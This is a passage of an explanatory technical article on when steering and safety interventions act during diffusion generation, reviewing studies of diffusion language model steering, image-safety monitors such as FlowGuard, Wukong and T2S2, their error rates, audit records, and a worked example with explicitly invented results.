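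The layer matters here too, with the strongest effects near the end of the network, at layer 29 of 32 in LLaDA. After a shift at layer 6, later layers mostly restored the original signal, so an early-layer edit can disappear within a single step.

Rulli and colleagues did not examine which words changed. Making the activations look "earlier" would not reopen tokens that the sampler has already fixed. It could still affect timing in samplers that fix tokens once confidence passes a threshold, because lower confidence would leave more positions open for longer. Scheduling an intervention doesn't require decoding this signal from the activations, since the sampler can count the remaining masks.

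*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that sparse autoencoder features can steer diffusion language models. Its score combines the gain in the wanted concept with the change in how natural the text is. At layer 27, Dream scored 0.38, compared with −0.02 for Qwen-2.5-7B, a left-to-right model. This supports steering in deep layers, but it doesn't show when steering works best, because Wang, Jiang and colleagues added the feature at all 30 steps.

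Wang and colleagues also found that the order in which the model fills in tokens changes how features develop. When the model started with the positions it was most confident about, the features at masked positions changed considerably and then stabilised. With a random order, they changed less. A steering window measured with one order may therefore need retuning for another, much as the right step number for an image model depends on its noise schedule.

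### Steering a left-to-right model

Early steering can matter even in a model that doesn't use denoising. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B, which writes from left to right, on GSM8K math problems. The model solved 24.5% when told to answer directly. Strengthening one feature while it generated the first token raised this to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when asked to reason step by step.

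He and colleagues then applied the edit at a single later token instead. The edit helped less the later they applied it. With one feature, most of the benefit disappeared after the first token, while with ten features it faded more gradually.

The first token explains much of this. In one example, the most likely first tokens without steering included "$", "16" and "12", which begin an answer, while with steering the most likely was "Let", which begins an explanation. Some direct answers are only about three tokens long, so once the model has written "16", the answer may be nearly over. "Early" here means early in the text, as it largely does in a diffusion model with four-token blocks.

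### Measured parallels and analogies

Experiments that change the output support two parallels with images. Disturbing or steering a text early can affect its meaning or sentiment more than doing so late, and limiting steering to part of the run can preserve quality. Different properties also form at different times, but the evidence for this comes from reading activations, and the order varies between models.

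Comparing meaning to layout and wording to texture is only an analogy. Gaussian noise hides small visual differences before large ones, while random masking hides words regardless of their importance. Late changes to wording can also matter more than late changes to texture, since a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Critical windows are also still an analogy for these models. Li and colleagues' theory can describe masking, but none of these text studies measures when a choice becomes nearly irreversible. Khilar's restart experiment could easily be adapted to text by counting how often the topic or sentiment changes when the model completes the same unfinished text again. The first test should use a model that fills in the whole text as one block, to keep position in the text from affecting the result.

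## Checking and recording generation while it runs

*SafeGuide* reports that unsafe content emerges at different times for different prompts. A monitor therefore checks each image as it forms and intervenes only when it finds a problem. However, the monitor has the least evidence of a problem at the stage when intervening is easiest.

In the two-cluster example, even a perfect monitor would often predict the wrong outcome at high noise. Once the outcome is clear, changing it takes a much larger push relative to the noise. If intervention is delayed until the evidence is clear, the only options left may be to discard the image or start again.

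### What the clean estimate shows

Classifiers made for ordinary pictures do badly on noisy ones, so many monitors inspect the clean estimate. Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, give a formula that covers both older diffusion models and flow matching. If the noisy picture is $x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t\varepsilon$ and the network predicts a velocity $v$, then

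$$D=\frac{b_t\,v-\dot b_t\,x_t}{b_t\,\dot a_t-\dot b_t\,a_t}$$

where a dot means the rate of change over time. For a flow model's straight path, this reduces to $x_t - t\,v$, as before. For a network that predicts the noise $\hat\varepsilon$, Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, use the equivalent

$$D=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

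The estimate costs almost nothing, because the sampler has already computed $v$ or $\hat\varepsilon$. Decoding it into pixels and running a detector cost more.

The clean estimate can mislead a detector because it averages the pictures that could still result. In the two-cluster example, with clusters at ±20, a sample at $x = 20$ and $\sigma = 40$ has a 62% chance of ending in the right-hand cluster, but its clean estimate is 4.9. If that cluster is unsafe, a detector that recognises only values near 20 will miss this sample. A detector trained on half-finished images can do better, because it can learn the probability of an unsafe ending (the committor) directly.

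In *DiffusionBrowser*, Hong, Ge and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in video, where a hand that might move up or down appears as a blurry patch. They reproduced it with a small model trained on four-frame clips of a dot that moves left, moves right or stays still. Its early estimates of the clean video sometimes contained several dots, which never happened in the training clips. Their solution is a preview decoder with four branches. Each branch learns to produce a plausible picture by itself, and another training term keeps the average of the four close to the true result.

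With the video model Wan 2.1, DiffusionBrowser previews a four-second clip in less than a second. Coarse shapes become recognisable around the fifth of 50 steps. Simple readouts of scene properties such as depth and surface orientation stop improving between steps 5 and 15, while predictions of the full-colour picture keep getting better. A user can stop an unpromising run at this point, or add fresh noise to the preview and generate variations of it.

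These previews are designed to help people choose a composition, and Hong and colleagues trained them on only 1,000 synthetic videos. They show one frame in four at roughly 208×120 pixels, so they could easily leave out a small weapon or a brief event. A safety check might therefore not work by step 5, even though the layout is visible by then.

### How accurate are early alarms?

*FlowGuard* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains one detector to work across several image generators. It uses a simple linear formula to convert the noisy compressed image into a 128×128 sketch, without computing the clean estimate. It then blurs the sketch, which averages out much of the noise but keeps large shapes. Training starts with nearly finished images and gradually adds noisier ones.

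The main test checks images at step 20 of 50, which is a noise level of about 2.3 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Human labels of the finished images provide the correct answers. The last column below follows from the reported precision, recall and test-set sizes:

| Image generator | Used to train the detector | Unsafe images caught | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 88% | 8% |
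| FLUX.2 | Yes | 90% | 16% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 89% | 17% |
| PixArt | Yes | 94% | 21% |
| Qwen-Image | No | 87% | 28% |

The detector caught only about 65% of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, two other generators it was not trained on.

Even the lowest of these false-alarm rates is too high for automatic blocking on an ordinary service. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests would produce an unsafe image. At the Stable Diffusion 3 rates, the detector would catch 88 of those images and also flag 792 safe ones, so only one alarm in ten would be correct. FlowGuard also stops at the first score above its threshold, so each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm.

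The checks become more accurate as the noise falls. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rises from 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 near the end. On a test set that is half unsafe, flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.67, so the earliest checks are only a little better than flagging everything.

The linear decoder makes frequent checks practical by cutting decoding time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds and peak memory by over 97%. Stopping a run at step 20 saves 60% of its denoising steps. But if only 1% of requests are unsafe, stopping correctly flagged runs saves about 0.5% of the service's total denoising. The main benefit of early detection is then the chance to correct the image.

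#### Judging the image or the prompt

The prompt alone reveals a lot about whether an image will be unsafe, which makes early detectors look better than they are. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) generated ten images with different seeds for each of 7,640 prompts and labelled every image separately. About 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image, but only 54% of the images were unsafe. For the I2P prompts used in many safety tests, the figures were 83% and 32%. A prompt's label is therefore often wrong for a particular image.

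The detector Wukong reads activations near the end of the U-Net at step 10. It uses the network's attention weights to check for regions that match seven words for unsafe content, such as "violence" and "sexual". The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random unsafe image scores higher than a random safe one. On I2P, Wukong's AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the best text-only filter. On prompts written to evade filters, its AUC was between 0.83 and 0.92, while no text-only filter exceeded 0.66.

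Wukong's AUC is above 0.7 at the first step. This fits the finding that activations already contain a rough layout at that point, but text filters reach similar AUCs without any image, so Wukong's scores may reflect the prompt. Comparing its scores across seeds of the same prompt would show how much they depend on the image.

The component timings suggest that a run stopped at step 10 takes about a quarter as long as a full 50-step run. For images that pass, the check adds less than 2% to the run time.

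An earlier detector shows how much the labels matter. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, trained a small classifier on the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts. They tested it at different steps, with I2P prompts as the unsafe class and ordinary photo captions as the safe one:

| Step of 50 | Accuracy | Safe prompts flagged when 95% of unsafe ones are caught |
|---|---|---|
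| 5 | 91.0% | 26% |
| 15 | 80.8% | 54% |
| 25 | 84.0% | 42% |
| 35 | 87.6% | 30% |
| 50 | 90.3% | 21% |

The classifier's high score at step 5 probably comes from recognising the type of prompt, since accuracy should rise steadily if it were judging the emerging image. At high noise, the network's prediction depends mostly on the prompt and little on the seed, and I2P prompts differ from photo captions in style as well as safety. Most images from I2P prompts are safe by Liu and colleagues' count, so 91% accuracy here is a poor measure of how well the classifier would judge images.

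### From an alarm to a correction

Sakurai and colleagues found a way to look late and still act early. Their method, T2S2, works as follows:

1. During the first 10 of 28 steps, it decodes the clean estimate and uses CLIP to compare it with each forbidden concept.
2. If a similarity exceeds 0.19, it pauses and adjusts the prompt's internal representation to bring the similarity down.
3. It restarts from the same initial noise with the adjusted prompt, and repeats the process if another alarm occurs.

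The quantity that it reduces is

$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \cos(z,e_k)-0.19\big)$$

where $z$ represents the clean estimate and $e_k$ a forbidden concept. Concepts below the threshold contribute nothing, so an image that never triggers an alarm stays exactly as it was. The adjustment to the prompt is the product of two small matrices, which limits how much it can change.

An alarm at step 10 leads to a correction applied from step 1, before the layout has formed. This takes extra computation and may change the composition. Step 10 starts at a noise level of about 3.1 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and about 6.3 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 with its usual shift, so the image can be seen much more clearly at that step in the older model.

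On P4D, a set of prompts optimised to produce nudity, T2S2 did much better than the two guidance methods:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 73% | 45% |
| SLD, maximum | 66% | 24% |
| SAFREE | 54% | 22% |
| T2S2, up to 3 rounds | 20% | 16% |
| T2S2, up to 5 rounds | 5% | 6% |

These rates are the shares of images that a nudity detector flagged. The detector's categories include exposed feet, bellies and armpits, so the rates overstate how many images were explicit.

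Allowing more rounds adds time only to runs that trigger an alarm. The median time for P4D prompts rose from 1.9 seconds with the smallest budget to 7.1 seconds with the largest, while the median for ordinary captions stayed near 1.9 seconds. False alarms may not be rare, though, because the median would stay about the same as long as fewer than half of the runs triggered one.

The tests that removed one cartoon character or artist's style at a time give a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Images of other characters changed by an average LPIPS of 0.03, compared with 0.69 for the target character. If a false alarm changes an image as much as a correct detection does, about 4% of the images of other characters triggered a false alarm. The same calculation gives 22% for artists' styles.

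Checking for more concepts also worsens results. In a smaller test, T2S2 left 23% of P4D images flagged when nudity was the only forbidden concept and 34% when the list also included Mickey Mouse, Elsa and Picasso. FID on ordinary captions worsened from 13.0 to 27.2, mostly after Picasso was added. In other failures, the unsafe content became detectable only late, or the correction replaced the subject with an abstract texture.

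#### Correcting one region

T2S2 regenerates the whole picture. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCtrl*, try to change only the unsafe part. At each step, a small added module compares locations in the image with learned representations of unsafe concepts and produces a mask $M$. Where $M$ is high, the output of the attention layer shifts from the original $Z$ to a safer version $Z'$:

$$Z_{\text{new}}=(1-M)\,Z+M\,Z'$$

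The mask has to be accurate, but in tests on faces, cars and horses, localisation was poor at high noise and stabilised only below $t = 0.2$, a noise level of about 0.57. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply most of the suppression late in generation.

Correcting only one region of the image still worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where nudity detections on I2P fell from 586 to 55. Applying the same suppression to the whole image reduced detections slightly further, to 48, but raised FID from 12.1 to 20.7. The regional correction therefore preserves image quality much better, though it is slightly less safe.

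This success seems to contradict the evidence that objects become hard to remove below a noise level of about 2.5, but covering skin with clothing may require only a local change of texture, while removing a chair means filling in the background behind it. Zhang and colleagues did not compare different starting times, so an earlier start with a rougher mask might work even better. *SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a later version, keeps the same detect-then-suppress design and reports better resistance to adversarial prompts.

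#### Adjusting the strength

An alarm need not be all or nothing. Han and Lee train a small network to choose a strength $a$ between 0 and 1 every few steps. Let $p_j$ be the change that the prompt makes to one value of the noise prediction, and $u_j$ the change that an unsafe prompt would make. Where the two have the same sign and $u_j$ is not negligible, the method subtracts

$$\kappa\,a\,\operatorname{sign}(u_j)\,\min(|p_j|,|u_j|)$$

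with $\kappa$ setting the maximum strength. Values that the prompt is not pushing in the unsafe direction stay unchanged. During training, the network earns a reward when a safety score improves and pays a penalty for moving the image away from where the unmodified step would have taken it. Improvements late in the run count for more, since the scores are more reliable then.

Graded corrections suit early monitoring, because a mild response to a false alarm does less harm than blocking the image.

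### What an audit record should hold

If a provider reports that an intervention made an image safe, someone else should be able to repeat the run and check. The following list is an inference from what changed the results in these experiments, and not an established standard:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model, sampler and software versions | Two networks or samplers can settle the same choice at different noise levels |
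| Seed, starting noise and any noise added later | A stochastic run cannot be repeated from its starting noise alone |
| Prompt, negative prompt and any changes to them | A switch partway through can change the subject |
| Noise level at every edited step | The same step number can mean very different noise levels |
| Guidance weight and formula | Papers define the weight in different ways |
| Layers, directions and strengths of edits, and which guidance run received them | Editing only the run with the prompt multiplies the effect by the guidance weight |
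| Detector version, threshold and all scores | Scores below the threshold reveal near misses |
| Output from the same noise without the intervention | It shows what the intervention changed |

Saving the starting noise is safer than relying on the seed, because different software or hardware may turn the same seed into different noise. For a 512×512 image in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the noise is only 16,384 numbers. A learned correction such as T2S2's is also worth saving, since it starts from random values and may come out differently if it is learned again.

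The unmodified output is the most awkward item to store, because it may be the image the provider wanted to prevent. Instead of storing it for every request, the provider could keep what is needed to regenerate it and let an authorised auditor do so. The auditor also needs a random sample of runs the detector didn't flag, to estimate how many unsafe images it missed.

### Testing two windows on the same seeds

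A small experiment shows how to use such records. Suppose we want to remove the egg from pictures of "a full English breakfast" in Stable Diffusion 2. We choose 100 seeds and a deterministic 50-step sampler, and run each seed three times:

- with no intervention
- with an early window, from $\sigma = 14.6$ to $5.1$
- with a late window, from $\sigma = 5.1$ to $2.3$

Both windows last 10 steps, which avoids the trade-off between length and strength in the equal-budget tests of safety guidance. We rescale each push so that it always moves the clean estimate by the same distance. With a fixed negative-prompt weight, the windows would differ in strength because the word "egg" changes the prediction by different amounts at different noise levels. The match is still imperfect because the sampler blends in about 10% of the clean estimate per step in the early window and 8% in the late one.

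Raters who don't know which version they are viewing check each picture for eggs and visible damage. To measure preservation, we compute LPIPS between each edited picture and its unedited version, excluding the area of the egg. We include only seeds where both windows removed the egg, so that failed removals don't count as good preservation. FID is unsuitable here because it needs thousands of images.

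These results are invented to show the analysis:

| Measure | No intervention | Early window | Late window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg present, among 80 seeds that normally produce one | 80 | 32 | 20 |
| Egg present, among 20 seeds that normally do not | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Change outside the egg (LPIPS) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Pictures with visible damage, out of 100 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The late window removes 60 eggs and the early one 48. Suppose that, when the results are matched by seed, both windows succeed on 44 seeds, only the late one on 16, only the early one on 4, and neither on 16. Only the 20 seeds where the windows disagree help show which works better. If the windows were equally effective, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. Treating the two sets of pictures as unrelated would give about 4%, which is weaker evidence from the same seeds.

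In this example, the late window also preserves the rest of the picture better, though the difference in visible damage, 9 pictures against 6, is too small to matter. The second row is a check for reverse activation, the backfiring that Ban and colleagues saw. It covers only 20 seeds, so the difference of 3 against 1 is only a reason to test further.

All of this concerns one prompt. More seeds would make the answer for English breakfasts more precise, but a general recommendation needs many prompts, with each prompt counted as one observation. Running each seed a fourth time, with an equally large push in a random direction, would help show whether some eggs disappear simply because the picture changed.
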